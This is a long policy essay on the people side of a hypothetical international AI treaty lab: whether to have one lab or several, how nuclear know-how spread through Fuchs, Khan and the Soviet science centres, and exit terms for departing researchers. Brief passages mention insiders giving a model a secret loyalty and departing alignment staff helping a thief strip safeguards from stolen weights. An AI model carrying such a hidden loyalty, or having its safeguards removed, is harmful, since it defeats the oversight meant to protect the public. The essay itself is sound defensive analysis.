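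Robert Oppenheimer's case shows the value of an outside job. The Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance in 1954, after he had opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. This ended his influence on weapons policy, but he was already director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and kept that job until 1966. A younger weapons designer with no university post would have been in a much worse position.

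Before the mid-1970s, government agencies did most of the advanced work on cryptography. James Ellis, at Britain's GCHQ, showed in 1970 that two people could in principle communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. GCHQ kept their work secret until 1997, and Ellis died shortly before it became public. Cocks stayed and became the agency's chief mathematician. His career suggests that a near-monopolist can keep some excellent researchers for decades without giving them public credit.

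But GCHQ lost much of the discovery's value by keeping it secret. Researchers in the United States published similar ideas in 1976 and 1977, and others built them into the security of the internet, while GCHQ had made little use of its own version. Outsiders also found mistakes in government designs. The National Security Agency designed the US government's Clipper chip with a feature that gave police access to the messages it encrypted. In 1994 Matt Blaze, at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed how users could defeat that feature.

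These cases are stronger evidence for outside review than for a general claim that monopolies do worse research. Successes inside secret agencies often stay secret, so the public record favours outsiders. The agencies' staff could also use their skills at nearby universities, while a ban covering most alignment-relevant models would leave researchers with fewer outside options.

### One project or several

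In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively conclude that merging Western projects would be "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. They describe the piece as a rough note and stress their uncertainty. Their argument applies only in part to a treaty lab, because they compare Western projects and don't assume a worldwide ban.

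Their most important point about staff is that a merger would leave fewer independent people with the skill and incentive to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside a single project could then more easily give its model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. Competitors also have reasons to examine one another's systems and publish safety research, if only to look more responsible. This work creates jobs for alignment researchers that a monopoly would have to create deliberately.

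Critics replied that every additional project is another chance to build a dangerous system, and that one failure could be catastrophic. If each of three projects independently had a 5% chance of such a failure, the chance of at least one would be about 14%. Supporters of having several projects answered that each is also another attempt to find an alignment method that works, which the others could then adopt. Competing companies might refuse to share that method, but a treaty could require its labs to share safety methods. The case for having several labs is therefore stronger under a treaty than among companies.

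One participant in the same debate cited fusion research as a warning about uniformity, claiming that decades of funding for ever larger tokamaks, the type of reactor ITER is building, had left too little money for other designs. Another replied that fusion had been held back by the lack of better magnets and electronics, so the difficulty had probably led to centralisation rather than the other way round. The example is therefore weak evidence for either side.

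Even Hausenloy and colleagues, who favour a monopoly, concede that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and each lab in the network they describe as an alternative would have its own scientific direction. Independent hiring would matter just as much for staff, because if all the labs shared one personnel office, a researcher who fell out with one director might be unable to get a job at any of them.

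Hadshar and Davidson suggest another arrangement, in which a single project does only the initial training and safety testing. It would have to share near-frontier models with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alignment researchers could then work on these models without joining the project, though more companies would have access to the models and might misuse or lose them.

Either arrangement could still fail if the employers agreed not to compete for staff. Caldwell and colleagues note that American franchise chains have often barred their outlets from hiring one another's workers. A treaty that created several labs should forbid such agreements. It should also let researchers keep their clearances when they change labs, because the right to move is of little use to someone who has to wait another eight months to start work.

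## How scientists carried know-how from shared programmes to national ones

Researchers who leave a treaty lab will remember much of what they learned there, and a member state that quits the treaty could call its people home. Something similar happened in the 1940s, when the atomic bomb programme shared by the United States, Britain and Canada broke up. Historians have traced what knowledge its scientists took to other countries and how much those countries still had to work out themselves.

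### Britain after 1946

In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed to work together on the atomic bomb for the rest of the war. According to Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, the British Mission at Los Alamos had no more than about 30 scientists, but almost a third of its long-term members led research groups.

The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended this cooperation. Prime Minister Clement Attlee had warned the American ambassador that Britain would build its own nuclear plants if the act passed, and in January 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the British scientists lost access even to their own reports, and the last of them left that April. Lee adds that some people in Britain came to welcome the exclusion because it forced the country to become independent.

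The British scientists had left their records at Los Alamos, so they wrote a manual from memory, according to a chapter MacKenzie wrote with Graham Spinardi in *Knowing Machines*. They could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but they knew much less about making the components, because no one on the team had been involved in everything. Klaus Fuchs was especially helpful. He had taken papers from Los Alamos, and he remembered a great deal because he had been reporting it to the Soviet Union without his British colleagues' knowledge.

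A 1944 plan assumed that fewer than 400 people could run a British atomic research establishment. By the start of 1952, the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them working on weapons. Britain tested its first bomb that October, five years after starting, while the Manhattan Project had taken three. The country had less money than the United States, and other parts of its government were slow to release skilled staff. Nobody can say how long Britain would have needed without its Los Alamos veterans.

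The United States resumed full nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had shown it could build weapons alone. A treaty lab that expelled a member might likewise turn a partner into a competitor within a few years, even if the expelled scientists stole nothing.

### Fuchs and the Soviet programme

Fuchs, a German refugee and communist who had become a British citizen, came to Los Alamos with the British Mission and helped design the plutonium bomb. He spied out of political conviction, not for money. Mackenzie and Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that in June 1945 he gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the design. He kept passing them information from inside the British programme, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The British Mission*, and confessed in 1950.

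No Soviet scientist had worked on the Manhattan Project, so the Soviet programme received only documents, though several spies supplied many of them. *Notes on Dark Sun*, reading notes on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a September 1944 letter by the Soviet programme's scientific head that mentions about 3,000 pages of new material. A physicist who joined the intelligence service after the war recalled finding about 10,000 pages in its safes.

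The Soviet team decided to copy the American bomb and still took four years. Its leader, Yuli Khariton, first asked for 70 people and was questioned about needing so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. Khariton later said that his team had to repeat all the American calculations and experiments. He had a reason to stress his own team's work, and MacKenzie acknowledges that the intelligence documents gave the Soviets enough confidence to try fewer approaches in parallel. David Holloway, a leading historian of the programme, estimated that the Soviet Union could probably have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which would mean that spying saved it two or three years. The project also required a new industry, trained staff and Stalin's willingness to give it priority over almost everything else in a ruined country.

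MacKenzie's chronology allows a rough comparison. The starting dates are approximate, since the Soviet Union also had a small wartime project.

| Country | Start | First test | Years | What came from an earlier bomb design team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | Nothing |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Documents |
| United Kingdom | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | People, memory and a few papers |
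| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | Apparently nothing |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Scraps of Soviet data |

Britain had people who had worked on the bomb, but it took longer to build its own than the Soviet Union, which had only papers. Money and political priority seem to have mattered more than whether the knowledge came from documents or people. China learned a little from two Soviet weapons designers. Their Chinese colleagues remembered Soviet designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak", but the two left behind shredded but legible data when Moscow withdrew its experts in 1960.

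### The French from Montreal

Several French scientists who had escaped the German occupation joined a laboratory in Montreal that Britain and Canada set up in late 1942. They worked on reactors and plutonium chemistry and had no part in designing the bomb. In July 1944, three of them secretly told General de Gaulle about the American project when he visited Ottawa.

Most of the French scientists went home after the war because they wanted to rebuild science in France. They took their skills and what they remembered of the work to the French atomic energy commission, which de Gaulle founded in October 1945. Lew Kowarski led the building of its first reactor, which began working in December 1948. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who had also worked briefly with the American plutonium chemists in Chicago, directed the commission's chemistry.

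France committed itself to nuclear weapons only in 1954. Until the British test of 1952, many in France thought only a superpower could build a bomb. By 1957 the weapons project had more than 750 staff, not counting those producing plutonium, and that number tripled in two years.

The Montreal scientists must have saved France time in building reactors, but the decision on weapons came eight years later, so it is hard to say how much sooner France got the bomb because of them. When they went home, nobody could have known what a later government would do with their skills. Scientists who leave a treaty lab could be in the same position if they join a peaceful national institute and its government later breaks the treaty.

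### Khan and Qian

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, started work in 1972 at a Dutch subcontractor to URENCO. The British, Dutch and West German governments had created URENCO to enrich uranium in centrifuges for power stations. Khan had access to a plant and translated secret technical documents. After India's nuclear test in 1974, he offered to help Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. His employer moved him to less sensitive work in autumn 1975, and he left for Pakistan that December.

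Khan took designs, supplier details and his own experience. In 1983 a Dutch court convicted him in his absence of attempted espionage, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he hadn't been properly summoned. Khan said Pakistan first enriched uranium in 1978. This was quick for a country with little relevant industry, but there is no firm estimate of how much time he saved. Pakistan also needed state money, a large staff and equipment from European companies willing to sell it.

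China reportedly gave Pakistan a bomb design and some enriched uranium in 1982. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, thinks this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, because its scientists still had to learn how to build the device. Khan later sold nuclear technology abroad, so money became a motive even if patriotism came first. Libya was one of Khan's customers, but Dennis doubts that anybody there could have used what Khan promised.

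Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, was one of the leading rocket scientists in the United States and had worked on secret military projects. In 1950 the US government took away his clearance because it believhe had been a Communist Party member, which he denied. When he tried to leave for China, officials detained him for about two weeks and then restricted his movements for five years. Prosecutors never charged him with spying, and officials let him go in 1955, during talks in which China released American prisoners.

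By the time Qian left the United States for China, he had been away from secret work for five years, so he mostly took general expertise and an ability to organise research. He became head of China's first missile institute in 1956. The Soviet Union also supplied missiles, drawings and training until 1960, and the first missile China built was a copy of a Soviet one. This makes it difficult to say how much time Qian saved. Dan Kimball, a former US Navy secretary, nevertheless called forcing him out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

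The authorities trusted Fuchs for years while he spied, and they drove out Qian without showing that he had given anything away. Tougher vetting might have caught Fuchs, but it would probably also drive out more scientists like Qian, especially in a treaty lab with staff from rival countries.

### Why skill is hard to move

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) attributes such delays to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and can't fully write down. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, because nobody learns it from written instructions alone.

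MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. The designers insisted that even the best computer programs couldn't replace judgement, which younger people learned by working beside older ones. Dennis reports that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only about 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

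This kind of skill decays without practice. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, the skill might disappear. Textbooks and drawings would survive, but anyone who wanted to build a bomb would have to reinvent much of the skill.

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves raise several of the good objections to this argument. Many designers opposed a ban on nuclear testing, so they had a reason to say that their judgement was irreplaceable and needed regular tests. But the minority in the laboratories who favoured a ban didn't deny the role of tacit knowledge, and neither did the computing specialists.

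The first test by every new nuclear state up to the mid-1990s seems to have worked, although most experts regard North Korea's first test, in 2006, as a partial failure. Livermore's first two tests failed even though its cleared staff could read Los Alamos's papers. If designers needed direct contact with an earlier team, the foreign programmes would probably have failed more often. Livermore had deliberately tried something new, which explains part of the difference and suggests that caution can compensate for missing experience.

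Skills can also be built into machines that others can buy. Dennis gives the example of PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory needed a technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine. Yet Iraq bought a lot of advanced equipment for its nuclear programme and hadn't built a bomb by 1991, after some 15 years, partly because it lacked skilled people. An Israeli air raid had also destroyed its reactor in 1981.

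Laboratories can also slow the loss of skill. Gusterson (2005) describes American weapons scientists training their successors on simulations after nuclear testing stopped. Losing skill may not be enough to make disarmament last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of skill as one change among several, alongside dismantling the materials and institutions that support the weapons.

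Dennis concludes, probably rightly, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but is unlikely to stop it. Someone who left a treaty lab could therefore shorten a hidden project's period of trial and error, but could not do the work of its whole staff.

### Lawful moves in AI

Sheehan and Zhuang describe the career of Yang Zhilin, who earned his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh. There he was the lead author of widely cited papers with some of the field's best-known people. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars and released some of the strongest open models.

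Yang's research was public, so he had no need to take secrets. He took research skill and a reputation that presumably helped him attract staff and investors. Unlike a country that trained the designers of another country's atomic bomb, the United States has also gained something from his move, because many American start-ups now build on Moonshot's models.

The Yao Shunyu who left OpenAI for Tencent is closer to the case a treaty lab would worry about, because he had worked inside a company that keeps its methods secret. KrASIA mentions him among the returnees leading Chinese AI development. His best-known early work, on language models that act as well as answer questions, was public before he joined OpenAI. Nobody appears to have accused him of taking anything from the company, but he presumably remembers which projects went well and which didn't, as anyone who changes jobs does.

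In the United States, people may generally use their skill and experience in a new job, but not a former employer's specific trade secrets, even ones they have memorised. A researcher who has become good at diagnosing failed training runs can do the same work elsewhere, but giving a new employer the old one's unpublished training recipe could be illegal. Knowledge of which experiments failed falls between these cases. It may count as a trade secret, but a former employer would find it almost impossible to prove that someone had used it to avoid repeating an experiment.

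That kind of memory can be valuable:

share of computing saved = share of experiments avoided × experimental computing ÷ total computing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a national project would need three units of computing for experiments and one to train its final model. If advice from a scientist who had left the shared project let it skip half the experiments, it would save 1.5 of the four units, or about 38%, and would still need the other 2.5. The scientist's advice would become less useful as methods changed.

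### Theft in AI

In the clearest recent prosecution, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied hundreds of confidential files to a personal account while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. The files concerned Google's chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. They could have helped someone build an AI data centre, but they didn't contain a finished model.

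Ding resembles Khan more than Fuchs, since he copied documents that he planned to use himself. But he wanted to build a business rather than offer his services to a government, as Khan did. The more recent charge that the OpenAI engineer hid a recorder remains unproven.

Ding stole files while Yao took a new job, so they should not be counted together just because both have links to China. Counting every returnee as a leak would make the problem look much larger than it is. A lab that treated everyone who left as a suspect would also risk repeating the mistake the United States made with Qian.

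### How AI differs from the bomb

AI researchers often reinvent one another's ideas within months. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining the training method. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model in January 2025 and published its method. OpenAI later said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek may not have developed its model fully independently. Still, most of the DeepSeek researchers Johnston and Zegart could trace had never worked abroad.

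MacKenzie and Spinardi noticed a similar effect with nuclear weapons. Once one country has succeeded, others know that the task is possible and roughly how hard it is. A treaty lab that used its models in public could not hide this from rivals. A researcher who left would therefore help a rival most with methods that outsiders had no reason to look for, or in a field where few people worked. Under a ban, there might be many such methods, because fewer outsiders would be able to reinvent them.

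Model weights have no real equivalent in the nuclear cases, because a copy of the weights is the finished model. Fuchs's papers described how to build a bomb, and the Soviet Union then spent four years building one. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its first Llama model, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. Running a copy takes far less specialised skill than training the original, because the necessary software is widely available.

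A thief who had the weights would still need chips to run the model, and many more to run thousands of copies or train a better one. The thief's model would also fall behind without people who understood how it was trained. A hidden project would therefore gain much more from having the weights, a few of the people who made them, and a state willing to supply the computers than from having any one of these alone.

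Alignment researchers might carry different know-how from other staff. They would know how the lab tested its models and where its safeguards were weak, which could help someone who stole a model remove those safeguards. But they could also make a hidden project's model more reliable, which would reduce the risk of an accident while making the model more useful to whoever controlled it. So it isn't obvious whether a hidden project would be more dangerous with good alignment researchers or without them.

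### The people who carried nothing away

These cases are famous because scientists carried know-how to national programmes, but others changed countries without any proof that they did. Joan Hinton worked as a young physicist at Los Alamos, moved to China in 1948, and spent most of her life there on dairy farms. An American magazine accused her of helping China build the bomb, but no evidence supported the claim. Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian physicist from the Montreal laboratory, moved to the Soviet Union in 1950 and studied particles for the rest of his career. Nobody has proved that he passed on weapons secrets.

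Fears about whole groups of scientists have also been exaggerated. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* raises the question of where new nuclear states found staff if not among these scientists. Dennis names only one former Soviet weapons scientist whom Iran apparently recruited. American programmes to give such scientists other work may have helped, so the small number of known cases doesn't show that the danger was imaginary.

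Of the 100 AI researchers Sheehan and Zhuang followed, ten went to Chinese institutions. Data on how common such moves are is rare. Two of the ten founded companies, two became leaders at large technology companies, and five became professors. These figures cover job moves, not theft. Anyone judging by Yang's case alone would greatly overestimate how much a typical departure helps a rival. But his case also shows why an average can mislead, since one unusually able person can matter more than the other 99.

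Historians know of four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, among a staff of several thousand. If the staff numbered 4,000, that is one spy per 1,000 people, and at the same rate a treaty lab with the 3,000 staff of the European plan would have three. The comparison is rough, because the Soviet Union was an American ally at the time and some scientists sympathised with it, while today's intelligence services may try harder. The count could also be too low, because historians publicly identified the fourth spy, Oscar Seborer, only in 2019, more than 70 years after he left Los Alamos.

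## Limiting what leavers can give a hidden rival project

A researcher who leaves a treaty lab can do serious harm only if several other things also go wrong. A government or company must want a secret project and recruit the researcher. It must also have enough computing power to use what the researcher knows, and hide its chips and staff until the work is finished. People the lab never hired could also join such a project, and they would far outnumber leavers.

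A worldwide ban would itself create most of these candidates. In a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). A ban would end frontier research at all these companies at once, though some staff could stay to run existing models. A lab with a few hundred research posts could hire only a fraction of the rest.

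The ban would also make the later steps harder, because hidden work would be a crime, inspectors would track chips, and anyone who knew about a project could report it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

### From displaced staff to a working project

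The number of people a hidden project could recruit is roughly:

recruits = people displaced × share willing × share a recruiter reaches × share who get away unnoticed

Suppose the ban displaces all 5,000 people. To use invented shares, 1% are willing, a recruiter reaches a fifth of those, and half of these get away:

5,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5 recruits

Five average engineers would make little progress on a frontier model. David Luan, as head of Amazon's AGI lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget. If 150 of the 5,000 are that good, and are as willing as everyone else, there is about a 14% chance that the five include at least one of them.

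The recruits would also need chips. Scher and colleagues propose banning training runs above 10^24 operations and, outside monitored sites, any cluster larger than 16 H100s (a high-end Nvidia chip) or the equivalent. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24. A run of 10^26 operations in one year would need about 8,000 chips, which are much harder to buy and power in secret.

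Research needs far fewer chips. Scher cites Peter Barnett's analysis of the ideas behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of these ideas with fewer than eight H100s or the equivalent. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small tests fail at larger scale, so a hidden team would eventually need more chips.

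Better methods can partly make up for a shortage of chips. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the computation needed for a given ability has fallen by two-thirds each year. If this continued for three years, 300 chips could do the work of 8,000. But the trend reflects the work of a whole industry, and five recruits couldn't sustain it alone. They might get help from AI systems, which Scher and colleagues note are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. Stealing a model that can do research might then help the project more than recruiting another person.

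A larger staff is harder to keep quiet. If each member independently had a 2% chance of reporting the project in a given year, a team of five would have a 90% chance of getting through the year without a report, while a team of 50 would have a 36% chance. The 2% figure is illustrative, and a state that housed its recruits in a closed town could probably lower it.

### The science centres in Moscow and Kyiv

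Governments faced a similar problem when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. Between 30,000 and 75,000 senior scientists had worked in its weapons institutes, and many lost their jobs or much of their pay. In 1992 the United States, the EU, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. A year later the United States, Sweden, Canada and Ukraine agreed on a sister centre in Kyiv. Both paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research, such as work on cancer drugs and reactor safety.

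GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit for the US Congress, describes how the centres worked. Scientists sent a proposal through their institute to their own government. If the government approved it, the centre passed it to the donors. American reviewers checked that the work had scientific merit and couldn't help anyone build weapons. They also checked that senior weapons scientists made up at least half the team. The centre then paid each scientist directly. Senior scientists received $20–22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4 a day.

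By March 2001 donors had put $328.5 million into projects at the two centres. Projects funded by the US State Department had employed about 9,700 senior scientists, at a cost of roughly $14,000 each. In 2000 American-funded projects employed about 6,500 senior scientists, between 9% and 22% of the total, depending on the estimate of their total number. Three-quarters of them spent four and a half months or less on this work, and auditors had no right to track what they did for the rest of the year. Four biological weapons institutes under the Russian defence ministry never submitted a proposal, so the programme did not reach some of the scientists who worried donors most.

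ISTC's *Fact Sheet* counts more than 76,000 grant recipients and over $1.2 billion in funded proposals by the end of 2017. By then the centre had left Moscow because Russia had decided to withdraw (The Moscow Times, 2011).

A related programme run by the US Department of Energy often paid the wrong people. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payments to about 6,450 scientists and found that more than half had never claimed weapons experience, and that 972 were born in 1970 or later, too late to have worked on Soviet weapons. Some institutes said the money helped them recruit and keep young staff. A fund for displaced AI researchers could avoid some of these mistaken payments by checking applicants against the companies' old payrolls.

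### Whether the money kept scientists at home

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, Ball and Gerber (2005) surveyed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists in Russia to measure the effect of Western assistance. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Among scientists who had received Western grants, 12% would consider it, compared with 25% of the others, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. A conference paper on the same survey, also titled *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, reports that Russian grants made no such difference. Contact with foreign colleagues may therefore have mattered as well as income.

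The survey wasn't an experiment, so the scientists who won Western grants may already have been more capable or friendlier to the West. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear scientists who mattered most. The State Department programme that supported the grants also paid for the survey.

Considering a job is also very different from taking it. According to the State Department, the question was about working in one of these countries for a year or more, and the work needn't have involved weapons. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, wrote that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories to try to make a living as traders and handymen. Scientists who are willing to work for a foreign government also need one that will hire them. *Bioweapons from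 Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that Igor Domaradskij, a former director of a bioweapons institute, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992 and reportedly got no reply.

If the survey's rates replaced the 1% in the earlier example, a hidden AI project would gain 60 recruits with a grant programme and 125 without one. Both numbers are almost certainly far too high, but the ratio suggests that good support might halve the number of recruits. That may not be enough, since the National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs could do damage. Age is another reason for caution, because older Russian scientists were less likely to consider such work and the AI researchers displaced by a ban would often be young.

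### Iraq after 2003

After invading Iraq in 2003, the United States first detained and interrogated many of the country's weapons scientists. That December, the State Department's *Redirection of Iraqi Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Experts* (2003) announced a two-year programme to give them civilian work. Voice of America put the cost at up to $20 million, including $2 million to open a centre in Baghdad. Scientists would receive stipends for training and seminars, then move to projects such as a desalination plant.

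About 120 scientists had found other work through the programme by January 2005, according to United Press International's *120 Iraqi scientists no more make weapons* (2005). Nobody knows how many of them would otherwise have left. The Christian Science Monitor's *A $20 million carrot to keep WMD scientists in Iraq* mentions key scientists who had moved to Syria and Sudan before the programme began, and a report that the head of the long-range missile programme had fled to Iran. The founders of a treaty lab should therefore have jobs ready on the day the ban begins, because the most sought-after people may have gone nine months later.

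### What draft treaties say about researchers

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium built around a limit on computing power. The MIRI draft of 2025 also restricts research by barring member states from funding, teaching or publishing prohibited work, though they could encourage research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis. The draft doesn't create a treaty lab, but its authors mention a jointly monitored development project as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

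Under Article IX, each member state would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who had done restricted research, and the researcher's home state could sit in to prevent misconduct. The treaty body could also monitor where these people worked. The commentary cites the Moscow centre as a precedent for keeping experts in peaceful jobs, but Article IX requires only the penalties.

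This monitoring would cover researchers whether or not they joined a treaty lab, so it would deter fewer people from joining than monitoring only the lab's staff would.

Article X protects whistleblowers. It cancels any secrecy agreement that would stop someone from reporting a violation, and it offers them and their families asylum. MAGIC's secrecy agreements would need the same exception. Scher suggests adding rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects.

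Scher's list of 28 possible measures also includes polygraphs and sting operations in which officials pose as recruiters. A sting might catch a researcher who is willing to be recruited, but it would also give honest researchers a reason to suspect every foreign colleague who offered them work.

### Terms for people who leave or never join

Limits on computing power do the least damage to recruitment because they restrict chips rather than researchers. They can't stop small experiments, but they make it much harder for a hidden rival to turn a leaver's ideas into a frontier model.

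Jobs for people the lab doesn't hire would reach the largest group. Suppose 3,000 of the 5,000 displaced staff find lawful work themselves, and the treaty's members pay the other 2,000 an average of $200,000 a year to work on permitted AI. This would cost $400 million a year, more than all donors spent on projects in Moscow and Kyiv over their first seven years. Three years would cost about 3% of the budget in the European plan. But some people the lab wants might prefer these jobs.

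Unlike retention pay, which keeps people at the lab, a pension gives them something to lose after they leave. The United States already takes pensions from federal employees convicted of espionage. A treaty lab could do the same to anyone convicted of working on a hidden project, and few honest candidates would object. But a rival state could easily replace the lost pension.

A paid notice period keeps leavers away from new secrets while the old ones go out of date. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was paying some British staff for up to a year during which they couldn't join a competitor. The benefit depends on how quickly know-how ages:

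share of value left = 0.5^(months of notice ÷ months for value to halve)

If know-how loses half its value in 12 months, a year's notice removes half of that value. If a ban slows outside research so much that know-how takes 36 months to lose half its value, the same notice removes only 21%. Candidates would probably accept a year's notice at full pay, though some would dislike being away from research for so long.

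Non-compete clauses reduce movement between employers. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, and Matt Marx and colleagues found that inventors there then changed employers less often. Marx, Jasjit Singh and Lee Fleming later found that the change also drove inventors to places that didn't enforce such clauses. The effect was strongest among inventors whose work was most influential, so a treaty lab that used these clauses might lose the people it most wanted to keep.

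The law also limits these clauses. California, where many candidates live, voids nearly all of them. Germany generally enforces them for at most two years, and only if the employer pays at least half of the person's former earnings. The US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide in 2024, but a court struck down the rule and the agency dropped its appeal the next year.

A treaty could override such limits on non-competes, but the clauses would still do little against a hidden project, because a contract won't stop someone who is prepared to commit a crime. Frontier work would be illegal everywhere else, so a non-compete would mainly keep leavers out of lawful AI jobs, and those jobs keep most of them from taking illegal ones.

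Suppose the lab compartmentalises its training methods among five teams of 20, and each person independently has a 1% chance of being willing to defect. There is a 63% chance that somebody is willing, but only a 0.02% chance that every team has such a person. Friends may defect together, so the true risk is higher. Compartments especially hinder alignment researchers, who often need to know how a model's training produced its behaviour.

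Travel limits can stop people from moving abroad, but they don't stop anyone from giving advice remotely. The lab has no power over passports, so member states would have to impose the limits. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing agents, but most leavers would have done nothing comparable. A majority of scientists in Ball and Gerber's survey supported controls on weapons researchers working abroad. But the scientists surveyed had grown up in a country that rarely let people leave. A researcher with parents overseas might refuse the job because of travel limits. Asking leavers to report foreign job offers for two years would deter fewer people from joining.

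### How strict terms can backfire

In the earlier hiring example, the lab settles at 100 researchers, of whom ten leave each year. If 1% of leavers would help a hidden project, the lab produces one willing defector every ten years. Suppose a package of travel limits and non-competes halves that percentage but cuts the share of candidates who accept an offer from 20% to 15%. The lab then settles at 75 researchers and produces a willing defector about every 27 years. The package reduces the staff by a quarter and the number of willing defectors by roughly six a century.

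This is a bad tradeoff unless a leaver could take the model weights, and access controls address that danger more directly. Strict terms may also keep unhappy people in the lab, where they can still learn new secrets and, like Fuchs, leak them while employed.

### Whether alignment researchers are a smaller risk

Alignment researchers are probably less dangerous to lose than capability researchers, who work on making models more powerful. Alignment researchers are fewer, and many chose the field because they worry about careless AI development. Those who design tests may never learn how the lab trains its models, which is the knowledge most likely to save a rival time.

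A job title is a poor guide to what somebody knows. Training a model to follow instructions is alignment work, and it also makes the model far more useful. At a lab like MAGIC, where safety researchers would also add capability, the safety and capabilities groups would largely overlap. Concern about AI doesn't guarantee loyalty either, because a researcher who thought a hidden project would succeed anyway might decide to help make it safer.

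Exit terms should therefore depend on what a person has seen. An evaluator who only queried the models could leave after a short notice period with no travel limits. Someone who knew a complete training method might have to serve a year's paid notice and report foreign job offers, whichever team they belonged to. Interpretability researchers with access to the weights would often face these stricter terms, and they may already be the hardest to recruit.
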